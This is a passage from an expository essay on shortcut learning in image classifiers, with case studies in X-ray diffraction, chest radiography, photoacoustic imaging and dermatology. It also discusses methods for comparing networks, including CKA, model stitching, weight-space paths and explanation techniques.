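A network for this task estimates a quantity instead of choosing a label. It might return 0.12 for a sample that is 12% beta, and researchers score it by the size of its errors, not by the share of right answers. In earlier work on the same alloy, Yue, Mehdi and colleagues trained CNNs on simulated patterns of pure alpha or pure beta and tested them on mixtures (*Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*). The mean squared error was 9.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, which has a square root of about 0.03, so a typical estimate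 was off by about three percentage points of beta. As with accuracy, two networks can have equal average errors and use different cues.

A team led by Redad Mehdi at Case Western Reserve University found such a pair and described it in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, one network, IE, was pretrained only on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. The other, ISE, was pretrained on ImageNet and then on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then trained both on the same 250 experimental patterns.

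Both networks were highly accurate in conventional tests. The team then ran robustness tests, which check whether a model's estimates stay accurate when conditions change, and made attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that seem to affect the output most. The results indicated that IE relied on background texture and pixel noise, while ISE relied on the Bragg reflections.

The simulated patterns probably made the difference because they contain little to learn from except the reflections calculated from the crystal structure, unless someone adds a realistic background. ISE would therefore already have responded to the rings before it was trained on the 250 real patterns. IE had to find a useful cue in those 250 images alone, starting from filters suited to photographs of dogs and cars.

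Heat is one possible reason that noise could predict the composition of a metal. In *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V*, Pagan, Willard and colleagues used video sequences of diffraction patterns to follow how the alloy's beta fraction changed during heat treatment. Hotter atoms vibrate more and scatter more X-rays into the background between the rings, so the background could track the beta fraction quite well in these sequences. Another possible reason is that neighbouring frames would share much of the same background, and a random split would put some in the training set and others in the test set. It is unknown whether either effect explains IE's success. If heat explains it, the background carries real physical information, but the network would go wrong on a sample that was heated and then cooled quickly, because such a sample can have a different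 mix of phases at the same temperature.

The two networks are good evidence that 250 images and a low test error do not always determine which cue a network uses. They tell us less about how either network would perform elsewhere, because Radar Digital gives no error figures for the conventional or robustness tests. Attention maps can be misleading, so they also need support from the robustness tests.

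### X-rays from more than one hospital

Medical researchers had run into similar problems years earlier, mostly with single models that did well at one hospital and badly at another. In a 2018 study in *PLOS Medicine*, John Zech and colleagues trained a CNN to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those two sources, but only about 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

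The two training sources had very different patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of the NIH ones. Given the size of the two collections, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without it. A rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH X-ray therefore has an AUC of

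(1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.86

That is higher than the real network achieved in Indiana. Another CNN could identify which of the two sources an X-ray came from with over 99.9% accuracy. The visible clues included the metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right, which differ between hospitals.

The hospital was both easy to recognise and highly predictive, as colour is in the museum's fish photographs. This is stronger evidence that the network relied on the hospital than the lower score in Indiana. Only about 40 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so that estimate is rough, and differences between hospitals in how ill patients are and how doctors describe what they see could also have affected the score.

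During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams made this problem worse by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and the rest from another, so the source predicted the label almost perfectly. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee audited networks trained on such data in a 2021 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on held-back images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the images and the text and markers near the corners, as well as the lungs.

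The audit also showed that testing at a second hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut's link with the disease is different there. Suppose two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and send everyone else to the radiology department. A network that recognises portable X-rays would do well at both, and the second test would appear to confirm that it had learned to recognise the disease.

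### Recognising the device

Changing only a shortcut's link with the label helps show how much the shortcut contributes. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) does this with photoacoustic imaging, a fairly new technique. The device sends laser pulses into the body. Tissue that absorbs the light gives off ultrasound, which the device records and converts into an image. Blood absorbs different colours of light depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the images can show blood supply.

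The researchers examined four devices of the same model and found that each left recognisable traces. Device 1 had four broken sensors out of 256, which caused streaks, and its images also contained rings of noise. In device 2, every eighth sensor registered signals slightly too early, which caused different streaks. The devices they tested in water also differed in sensor noise and in the laser's energy at different wavelengths.

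Bender and colleagues tried to remove these traces from images of 295 people's calves taken with devices 1 and 2. They filled in readings from the broken sensors, corrected the early signals, reduced the ring noise, averaged repeated images and aligned the depth of the skin. On a scale where 0 means no dependence, the images' dependence on the device fell from 0.44 to 0.19. Their dependence on whether the person was ill barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.043. The corrected images therefore still depended more than four times as strongly on the device as on the disease.

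A CNN trained to recognise the device from the corrected images had an AUC of 1.0. It did just as well when the researchers removed everything above the skin, where many of the streaks were. Using all six wavelengths, it reached 0.98 on a patch 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image. With only one wavelength, it reached 0.74 on patches that size and 0.89 on patches 6 millimetres square. The traces were therefore spread over the whole image, and much of the information in them probably came from differences between wavelengths.

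A recognisable device does no harm if it is unrelated to the diagnosis. The researchers next trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the legs. The two devices had imaged similar numbers of healthy people and patients, so the full collection had almost no link between device and disease. The researchers could create a link of any strength by selecting which people to include. They measured it with a correlation coefficient *φ*, which is 0 when device and disease are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the device perfectly predicts the disease.

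If half the people are ill and each device images half of them, a rule that looks only at the device is right on a share

(1 + |*φ*|) / 2

of images drawn from the same source. With a link of strength 0.5, the rule is right 75% of the time and has an AUC of 0.75. Bender and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.77 for detecting the disease. On test images with the same link, a network that knew only the device would therefore be almost level with one that had learned to detect the disease. On images without the link, the device rule would drop to 0.5, and if the devices changed places it would drop to 0.25.

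Real networks can combine both cues, and the one trained with a link of 0.5 seems to have done so. It performed well when the link in the test images was the same or stronger, and got steadily worse as the link weakened and reversed. A network trained without the link performed about equally well throughout. The researchers also compared results between the two devices separately for healthy people and patients. The table shows the difference in percentage points, with the 95% interval in brackets.

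| Difference between devices | Trained with a link of 0.5 | Trained without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people correctly identified | 50 (19 to 75) | 7 (includes zero) |
| Patients correctly identified | 31 (0 to 62) | 13 (includes zero) |

The network trained with the link tended to call people ill if device 1 had imaged them and healthy if device 2 had. A network that used only the device would show a difference of 100 points in both rows, and networks reached this when the link in training was perfect. With a link of 0.5, the network must still have used some information from the tissue. The intervals are wide because the test groups were small, but the bias was evident with a link of 0.25 and grew as the link got stronger.

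Heat maps were consistent with these results. Without a link between device and disease, the highlighted areas were mostly in the middle of the image, where researchers expect the disease to affect the tissue. As the link got stronger, they moved towards the area above the skin and finally to an arc that matches the ring noise of device 1. The maps are useful here because the researchers already knew from the accuracy figures that the networks relied on the device. A vision transformer had the same pattern of bias as the CNN.

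Even after training without the link between device and disease, the network's early layers still responded more to the device than to the disease, though this had little effect on its answers. An auditor who tested only whether the device could be decoded from the network's internal activity would have been suspicious of a network that treated the two devices about equally. Bender and colleagues distinguish how detectable a trace is from how useful it is for predicting the label, much as Hermann and colleagues distinguished availability from predictiveness. The corrections made the trace less detectable, but this did not make enough difference, while balancing the data made the trace useless for predicting the label.

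A study with 100 healthy people and 100 patients could still image most of the patients with one device and most of the healthy people with another, which would make the device a possible cue. Using one device for everyone does not fully solve the problem, because sensors wear out and engineers update the software. If a study images its healthy volunteers in spring and its patients in autumn, the condition of the device can become a cue.

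The experiment has two main weaknesses as an audit of devices. Devices 1 and 2 were different versions of the same model, one with European certification and one without, so some of the traces may reflect the version rather than the device itself. All the images also came from one reconstruction method, and another might leave weaker traces. Neither weakness affects the finding that a network will use the traces once they predict the disease. But the researchers set the strength of the link between traces and disease themselves, so the results can't show how strong such links are in existing medical studies.

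### Five classifiers for skin cancer

Device traces are fairly easy to audit because the records show which device took each image. No record lists every property of a photograph of skin, so an auditor needs a way to find cues that nobody has named. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, DeGrave and colleagues used generated images to look for such cues in five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that look like it. Some of the classifiers came from academic research and others from smartphone apps.

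For each classifier, a generative model learned to make counterfactual images, which are realistic alterations of a photograph that change the classifier's prediction. Dermatologists then compared the versions of each photograph and described what had changed. If the version with the higher melanoma score usually has a darker spot, for example, the classifier probably uses darkness as a cue.

Dermatologists use some of these cues themselves, such as the pattern of pigment within the spot. Other cues were undesirable, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends largely on the camera and the lighting, so a classifier that relies on it could label the same spot differently in photographs taken in two different rooms.

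The texture of the surrounding skin is harder to judge. Years of sun exposure change the skin's texture and raise the risk of melanoma, so a rough background may be evidence about the patient. But the texture could equally reflect differences between the clinics that supplied the training photographs. The counterfactual images can show that texture affects the score, but not which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to check whether texture still predicts melanoma among patients photographed at the same clinic with the same camera.

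A heat map may mark a spot without showing whether its colour, size or outline mattered. A counterfactual image shows a specific change, and the classifier's new score confirms that the change as a whole had an effect. But the generator often alters several properties together. If it makes a spot darker and its edge more ragged, an auditor would have to alter each property separately to learn how much it contributed. Dermatologists can describe only what they see, so this audit could also have missed a classifier's use of compression traces.

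The five classifiers had different developers and training data, and had not been selected for equal accuracy. One might use a poor cue because it is less accurate overall. The differences in their cues are therefore weaker evidence about equally accurate models than the titanium pair provides.

### How common such cases are

Researchers tend to audit a model when they already suspect a problem, and an audit that finds a striking shortcut is easier to publish than one that finds nothing. The COVID-19 networks were also trained on data collected in an unusually bad way. The number of published failures is therefore a poor guide to how many working systems rely on shortcuts.

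The links between cues and labels are easier to estimate, because they depend on the data and not on which models someone chose to audit. In the pneumonia study, the figures for the two hospitals give a *φ* of about 0.5, as strong as the link Bender and colleagues used for their biased network. The link in the pneumonia study arose because the hospitals treated different patients.

Weaker links can arise by chance. If device and disease are unrelated, the *φ* in a sample of *n* people varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. For 50 people that is 0.14, so roughly one study in 13 would have a link of 0.25 or stronger, the level at which the photoacoustic networks already showed bias. For 500 people, a link that strong would almost never occur. If the small study were split at random, the test images would usually have a similar link, and relying on the device would raise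 the test score. Anyone with a record of which device took each image can calculate *φ* before training a network.

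## Comparing what happens inside the networks

An auditor usually has to suspect a cue before testing for it, whereas comparing the activity inside two networks requires only the networks and some images. However, networks that use the same cues do not always have similar activity, and networks that use different cues can. If similar activity reliably indicated shared cues, and different activity indicated different cues, researchers could have told the two titanium networks apart without knowing anything about noise or Bragg reflections.

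### Same outputs, different activity

Consider a network with two layers of weights and no other operations. The first layer, *W*<sub>1</sub>, turns an input *x* into hidden activity *h* = *W*<sub>1</sub>*x*, and the second layer, *W*<sub>2</sub>, turns that into the output *W*<sub>2</sub>*h*. Take any matrix *A* that has an inverse, multiply the first layer by *A*, and multiply the second by *A*<sup>−1</sup>:

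(*W*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sup>−1</sup>)(*AW*<sub>1</sub>) = *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>

The output stays the same for every input because *A*<sup>−1</sup> undoes *A*, but the hidden activity changes from *h* to *Ah*.

Suppose the first hidden unit records orange colour and the second records stripes. An orange plain fish produces the activity (1, 0) and a blue striped fish produces (0, 1), so the two activity vectors are at right angles. Now let

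*A* = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

The new first unit adds the two old ones, and the second stays as it was. The vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. The new second layer recovers the colour by subtracting the second unit from the first. The two networks would still give the same outputs if the images were changed, for example by recolouring the fish or removing the stripes.

Braun and colleagues worked out every solution with the lowest possible training error for networks of this kind. Most leave the hidden activity almost unconstrained. In one of them, the activity for the training items forms the outline of an elephant when plotted as points. But if the weights are also as small as possible, the activity is fixed except for rotations and reflections, so all such networks have the same pattern of similarities between items.

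Good accuracy on new data does not force a network into this compact form. Resistance to noise in the inputs doesn't either, because the damage from such noise depends only on the product *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>. Resistance to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the damage grows with

‖*W*<sub>1</sub>*X*‖² + ‖*W*<sub>2</sub>‖²

where *X* contains all the inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the inputs are the two fish and both layers simply copy what they receive, this comes to 2 + 2 = 4. After the change by *A* it is 3 + 3 = 6. Small random errors in the weights would therefore harm the second network more, although without such errors the two networks behave identically.

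Braun and colleagues also tried this with a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activity until the responses to 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. They had to construct this network deliberately, and the same network had a compact representation after ordinary training from small starting weights. The result therefore shows that such hidden activity is possible, but not that developers usually get it.

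Networks can also use different cues even when their internal activity is the same. For example, Park and colleagues' two classifiers used different cues but differed only in their final layer.

### Similarity of activity patterns

The most common way to compare activity is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers show the same *n* images to both networks and record one layer of each in a table, with a row for every image and a column for every unit. They subtract each column's average, which gives two tables *X* and *Y*, and calculate

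CKA = ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖² / (‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖ · ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖)

CKA is high when images that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. A value of 1 means the two patterns are the same apart from rotation and overall size, so shuffling the units does not change CKA. But changes like *A* do affect it. If all four combinations of colour and stripes are equally common, the two fish networks with identical outputs have a CKA of 3/√14, or about 0.80.

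CKA also does not measure how later layers use the activity. Neither does representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that measures how differently a network responds to each pair of images, then correlates these differences between two networks. Hermann and Lampinen applied it to CNNs trained to name the shape, texture or colour in their synthetic images. Networks trained on the same property were much more similar than networks trained on different properties, so here the comparison did reflect a difference in cues.

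Similarity values are hard to interpret on their own. The average similarity was 0.62 between two networks trained on shape, 0.41 between two trained on texture, and 0.62 between two untrained networks. A network trained on one property was more similar to an untrained network than to one trained on another property. So no single threshold could show whether two networks use the same cue.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two further problems. First, CKA tends to rise with the number of units in a layer, even if the networks have nothing in common. For two layers of *d* unrelated random units compared on *n* images, the expected value is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), so two layers of 1,000 units compared on 1,000 images would score about 0.5 by chance. Correlations between real units change this figure but don't remove the problem.

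The second problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the images in one network's table many times and recalculating the score, including the search for the best layers. This shows how high the score can get when the images no longer correspond. If *τ* is a high value from these shuffles, a real score *s* above it becomes

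(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

and anything below it counts as zero. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes about 0.09.

### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activity. Researchers join the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B with a small linear layer, the stitch, and train only the stitch. If the combined network is at least as accurate as B, they count the two networks as compatible at the layers where they were joined. Many have taken compatibility to mean that the networks contain similar information.

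*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) tests that interpretation with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the main set of images, each digit had its own background colour. One network was trained on digits with random backgrounds, so it used shape. Another was trained to name the background colour while the digits varied at random. Both were over 98% accurate on the main set. When the researchers joined the colour network to the shape network, the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone at every layer they tried.

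The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a sender trained only on plain patches of colour, and trained and tested the stitch on such patches. The receiver, trained on grey digits, scored 99.0% on them. The combined network scored 100% on the colour patches, although they contained no digits. Even random numbers worked as a sender, as long as they formed ten clusters.

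Stitching also worked between some networks trained on real data. The researchers joined the front of an ImageNet network to the back of one that recognised birdsong from pictures of the sound. The combined network sorted photographs from ten ImageNet classes with 88.4% accuracy. The original birdsong network was 78.0% accurate on birdsong.

According to Smith and colleagues, the sender had already separated the classes into clusters, so the stitch only had to move each cluster to a position the receiver used for one of its own classes. When they added noise to make the random clusters overlap more, accuracy fell. In the museum, a colour network might produce +1 for orange and −1 for blue, while the back of a stripe network treats +1 as striped and −1 as plain. A stitch that passed the number on unchanged would be right on every photograph in the collection, but would wrongly label a blue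 striped fish as plain.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues could join an ordinary ImageNet network to the back of one trained on stylised images. The combination reached 74.3% on ordinary photographs, compared with 60.2% for the stylised network alone. In the other direction they got at most 49.2% on stylised images, well short of the ordinary network's 76.1% on ordinary photographs. The two networks prefer different cues, but this alone can't explain the failure, because it was also true in the direction that worked. The researchers suggest that the stitch failed because the stylised network had low accuracy on its own task.

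*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) mathematically bounds a stitched network's error in terms of kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. Similar activity can therefore guarantee a good stitch, but stitching well doesn't prove that two networks had similar activity. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's activity instead of the right labels.

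In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one network on CIFAR-10 pictures with added pixels whose colour revealed the class, and another on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Without the added pixels, the first network was barely better than chance. Yet all the forms of stitching they tried, including direct matching, rated the two networks as highly similar in the deeper layers.

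One solution is to train the stitch on artificial images. For each training picture, a program starts with random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same activity in the sender as the original picture does. If the sender relies only on the added pixels, the new image must contain those pixels but need not contain a cat. Training then adjusts the stitch so that the combined network responds to this image as the receiver does on its own. Because the receiver detects no cat in the image, the stitch can't learn to turn the sender's response to the added pixels into the receiver's response to a cat.

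In tests on real pictures, agreement between the combined network and the receiver fell to chance when the sender relied on pixels. It fell less when the sender differed from the receiver only in its random seed. The method also revealed differences between ordinary and adversarially trained networks that standard stitching had missed. One would expect these differences if ordinary networks use many cues that adversarial training discourages.

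Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of similarity to check their results against, so they had to judge the method by whether it separated networks they already knew to be different. The method also requires choosing a stitching objective, and no single objective worked best for every architecture.

### Paths between two sets of weights

The methods so far compare activity. Another approach compares the weights and asks whether one network can be changed gradually into another without making more errors along the way. The simplest route is a straight line. If the networks have the same architecture and weights *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub>, the points on the line are

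*θ*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*θ*<sub>1</sub> + *tθ*<sub>2</sub>

with *t* running from 0 to 1. At *t* = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two. If the error rises well above its level at both ends, the line crosses a barrier.

A barrier can appear between two networks that use the same cues if their units are in a different order. Suppose both use colour and stripes, but the first unit responds to colour in one network and stripes in the other, and the second unit does the reverse. Averaging the networks mixes the two cues in both units. Researchers therefore reorder one network's units to match the other's before drawing the line between the networks, although they may not find the best order.

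Lubana and colleagues tested networks known to use different cues. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, in a position determined by the class, and trained 18-layer CNNs on pictures with and without boxes. The straight line between the weights of a network that used the box and one that did not crossed a barrier of high error, even after the neurons were reordered. But they found a curved path with low error by training a set of weights for the path to bend towards. They also showed that some low-error path must exist if the networks are large enough. So a low-error path can connect networks that use different cues, but it may not be straight.

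From this, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight path of low error connects two networks, even after reordering, the networks must use different cues. They also note that networks connected by such a path can still use different cues. Suppose a museum classifier adds up colour and stripes with weights 1 − *t* and *t*. It uses only colour when *t* is 0 and only stripes when *t* is 1. The two cues always agree in the museum's photographs, so the classifier is right at every value of *t* from 0 to 1. Lubana and colleagues' analysis of a simplified case suggests that networks using different cues can be connected this way only if the cues are similarly complex.

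The path test and CKA can also disagree. The two fish networks with identical outputs had a CKA of 0.80, but the straight line between their weights has no barrier. Every network on that line gives exactly the same outputs, because the changes to the two layers cancel out.

Lubana and colleagues used the conjecture to change which cue a network relies on. They started with a network trained on pictures, 60% of which had a box, and trained it further on 2,500 pictures without boxes. Ordinary further training left it close to its starting point. Their own method also required that the straight line back to the original network cross a barrier, and that the average activity for each class be the same with and without the box. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last column, the box stays in place but the picture behind it changes, so a high score means the network relies on the box.

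| Further training | No box | Matching box | Box moved at random | Picture changed, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| With the two requirements | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on pictures without a box. A developer who tested only on such pictures would slightly prefer the network that still follows the box when one is present. The method's success supports the conjecture, but not decisively, because the second requirement directly discourages the network from responding to the box.

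### Whether good networks converge

Some researchers argue that successful networks end up with much the same representation whatever their training. One line of evidence comes from shared dictionaries of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to describe another network's activity as a combination of a few entries from a long list. If *H* is the table of activity, it looks for

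*H* ≈ *ZD*

Each row of the dictionary *D* is a pattern of activity, and each row of *Z* records how much of each pattern one image contains. Most entries in *Z* are zero, so each image contains only a few patterns. Researchers can look at the images that share a pattern to guess what it represents. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the method to several vision networks by learning one set of concepts for all of them. Earlier researchers built a separate dictionary for each network and then looked for matches.

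Finding the same concept in different architectures is evidence that they encode similar things. But the dictionary describes activity, so a shared entry for "stripes" would not show that both networks use stripes to choose a label. The dictionary is also trained to reproduce activity accurately, so it may leave out a cue that changes the activity only slightly, even if the label depends on that cue.

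*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Its main measure was mutual nearest neighbours. Researchers give photographs to a vision network and the matching captions to a language model. For each pair, they list the *k* other pairs with the most similar activity in each model and calculate the share that appears on both lists. In a collection of 1,024 pairs with *k* = 10, unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks, which was part of the evidence for the hypothesis.

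When Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction, the upward trend largely disappeared for CKA and other measures that compare the whole pattern of activity. The networks still matched on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger's team therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" version of the convergence hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which items are near each other.

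Even the trend in neighbours may depend on the size of the collection. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 pairs to as many as a million, the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models became much weaker. One possible reason is that in a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a dog may be any other dog. A large collection contains thousands of dogs, so the two models must agree on much finer distinctions.

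Researchers still disagree about what the evidence shows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures Gröger and colleagues contrasted differ both in whether they look at local or overall structure and in whether they compare distances or only the identity of the neighbours. The contrast alone therefore can't show which difference matters.

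*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares trees that link all the inputs by the shortest possible connections. About 88% of the connections that vision and language models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, which suggests that much of the shared structure is local.

Networks can also be similar because of their architecture rather than what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.61 between trained models and 0.86 between untrained ones, so training had made the models less alike. The study tested only language models, but Hermann and Lampinen's CNNs trained on texture were also less similar to one another than untrained CNNs were.

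Two networks can agree perfectly about which images are neighbours and still rely on different cues. For example, a museum might have 11 photographs of each of 100 kinds of fish, where every kind has its own colour and its own pattern. A network that groups the photographs by colour and one that groups them by pattern would both list the other ten photographs of the same kind as each photograph's neighbours. To tell the networks apart, researchers would need photographs in which colour and pattern conflict, just as they would when comparing the networks' answers.

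*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how small changes to a model's activity affect its output, rather than comparing the activity itself. It reports that language and vision models approximately match, up to a rotation, and tests whether directions carried over from one model have the expected effect in the other. This comparison is more relevant to which cues a network uses, because it would exclude information that never affects the output.

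### Information that a network has but may not use

Networks that favour texture contain a lot of information about shape. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, froze the weights of several ResNet-50 networks and trained a three-layer add-on to draw the object's silhouette from their activity. They scored each drawing by dividing the area where it overlapped the true silhouette by the total area the two covered. The add-on scored 79.8% with an ordinary ImageNet network and 58.0% with an untrained one. Training the whole network for this task raised the score only to 82.2%, so the ordinary classifier already contained nearly all the information needed to draw the silhouette.

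They also estimated how many of the 2,048 units in the last stage encode shape and how many encode texture. For shape, they showed the network two versions of a picture with different textures and checked whether a unit responded similarly to both. For texture, they used different pictures with the same texture. The table also lists the shape scores from the original cue-conflict test.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape score | Silhouettes, ordinary images | Silhouettes, stylised images | Shape units | Texture units |
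|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 79.8% | 45.7% | 349 | 692 |
| Stylised | 81% | 76.4% | 60.3% | 536 | 477 |
| Both, then ordinary | 23% | 77.8% | 44.5% | 376 | 640 |

On ordinary images, the add-on recovered slightly better silhouettes from the network that favours texture than from the one that favours shape. The quality of the silhouettes therefore does not show which cue a network favours. On stylised images, the network that favours shape gave the better silhouettes, so the one that favours texture may have found outlines partly by detecting where one texture ends and another begins.

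The add-on itself also contributes to the scores. With one layer instead of three, it scored 70.6% on the ordinary network and 48.0% on the untrained one. The unit counts are rough too. A BagNet limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches still had 276 "shape" units, although it can't detect a whole outline. These units probably respond to short edges, which remain when the texture changes.

Hermann and colleagues decoded categories instead of silhouettes from networks' responses to the cue-conflict pictures. A linear classifier identified the texture category with 80.9% accuracy and the shape category with 66.2% from ResNet-50's activity just before the network averages it over the image. Shape was harder to decode after the averaging. The network may therefore lose some information about shape before it chooses a label, which would help explain how it can encode shape and still answer by texture.

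A cue can also dominate a network's activity without being more important to its answers. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two properties of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The networks learned both perfectly, and each property determined one of the two outputs. Yet in *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%.

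Easy properties take up more of a network's activity than hard ones, partly because networks learn them first. When researchers taught the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Hard properties can also be calculated in several ways, which spreads them over more varied patterns of activity. Properties present in 10% of examples also took up less of the activity than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

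The property that accounts for most of a network's activity is not always the easiest to learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained CNNs to report the colour, shape and texture of objects in synthetic images. Colour accounted for most of the activity in plain CNNs. In ResNets, which have extra connections that let information skip layers, shape accounted for most of it, although colour was still the easiest to learn. When each image contained three objects and the networks were trained on a different set of questions, colour and texture dominated in the ResNets instead.

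A network can record a cue without using it, which can mislead any comparison based on the overall pattern of activity. Suppose a fish network's hidden layer records colour three times as strongly as stripes, but its final layer uses only the stripes. If all four combinations of colour and stripes are equally common, the hidden layer's centred kernel alignment (CKA) is 0.99 with a layer that records only colour and 0.11 with one that records only stripes. CKA therefore makes the hidden layer look almost identical to the colour-only layer, even though colour has no effect on the network's answers.

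Lampinen and colleagues found the same effect in trained networks. Networks that output both the easy and the hard property looked very similar to networks that output only the easy one and very different from those that output only the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks.

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can change the part of its activity that represents that information and see whether the answer changes, as Huang and Chang did with their counting network. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between strings with and without a property, then added a multiple of that difference to the network's activity or subtracted it. Doing this for the hard property reversed the network's answers about that property and, unless the change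 was extremely large, left its answers about the easy one alone. Reversing the answers about the hard property took a much smaller change than reversing those about the easy one, because the hard property accounted for so little of the activity.

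## Whether explanation methods can tell such models apart

Comparing the activity of two networks shows how similar they are, but not which cues each one uses. Researchers have built explanation methods to identify those cues. Each method takes a trained model and produces something a person can inspect, such as a coloured map or a set of pictures.

The most common product is a heat map, which marks how much each pixel of an image matters to the model's answer. The simplest kind plots the input gradient, or how sensitive the model's score is to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients compares the image *x* with a blank image *b*:

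importance of pixel *i* = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>) × average gradient at pixel *i* on the way from *b* to *x*

These values add up to the difference between the two images' scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

In feature visualisation, a program starts with random noise rather than a photograph and adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit in the network responds as strongly as possible. If the picture fills with feathers, the unit presumably detects feathers.

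A concept test starts with a person's guess. The standard example is whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. In the best-known version, TCAV, the researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, records the activity *h* that they produce in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights give a direction **v** that stands for "striped". For each zebra photograph, the researcher then calculates

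*S* = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to *h*) · **v**

If *S* is positive, a small step in the striped direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. Unlike a probe, the test therefore measures the effect on the output as well as whether stripes can be decoded.

Counterfactual images, the altered photographs that helped dermatologists audit skin-cancer classifiers, are another kind of explanation. Researchers also explain models with sparse autoencoders. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats people's guesses about what the resulting features mean as hypotheses that still need testing.

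### One animal and two rules

A heat map shows where a cue is, which is not enough to tell apart two cues that lie on the same pixels. Suppose the museum's photographs all show the fish in the same position, with *N* pixels on its body. The colour rule's score is the average of red minus blue over those pixels. The stripe rule adds the brightness of the pixels where kind A has light bands, subtracts the brightness where it has dark bands, and divides by *N*.

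Under either rule, every body pixel affects the score equally strongly and no background pixel affects it. Programs that draw gradient maps usually ignore the sign of the effect, combine the three colour values and rescale the result. Both maps then show the same evenly lit fish. The raw gradients differ, because the stripe rule's gradient changes sign from band to band, but such patterns are much harder to read in a deep network.

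In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested people on a problem like this. They generated pictures of two kinds of block animal that differed in leg position. Colour and block shape also correlated with the kind of animal, and both cues occupied the same pixels. A network learned to tell the animals apart with 96.7% accuracy.

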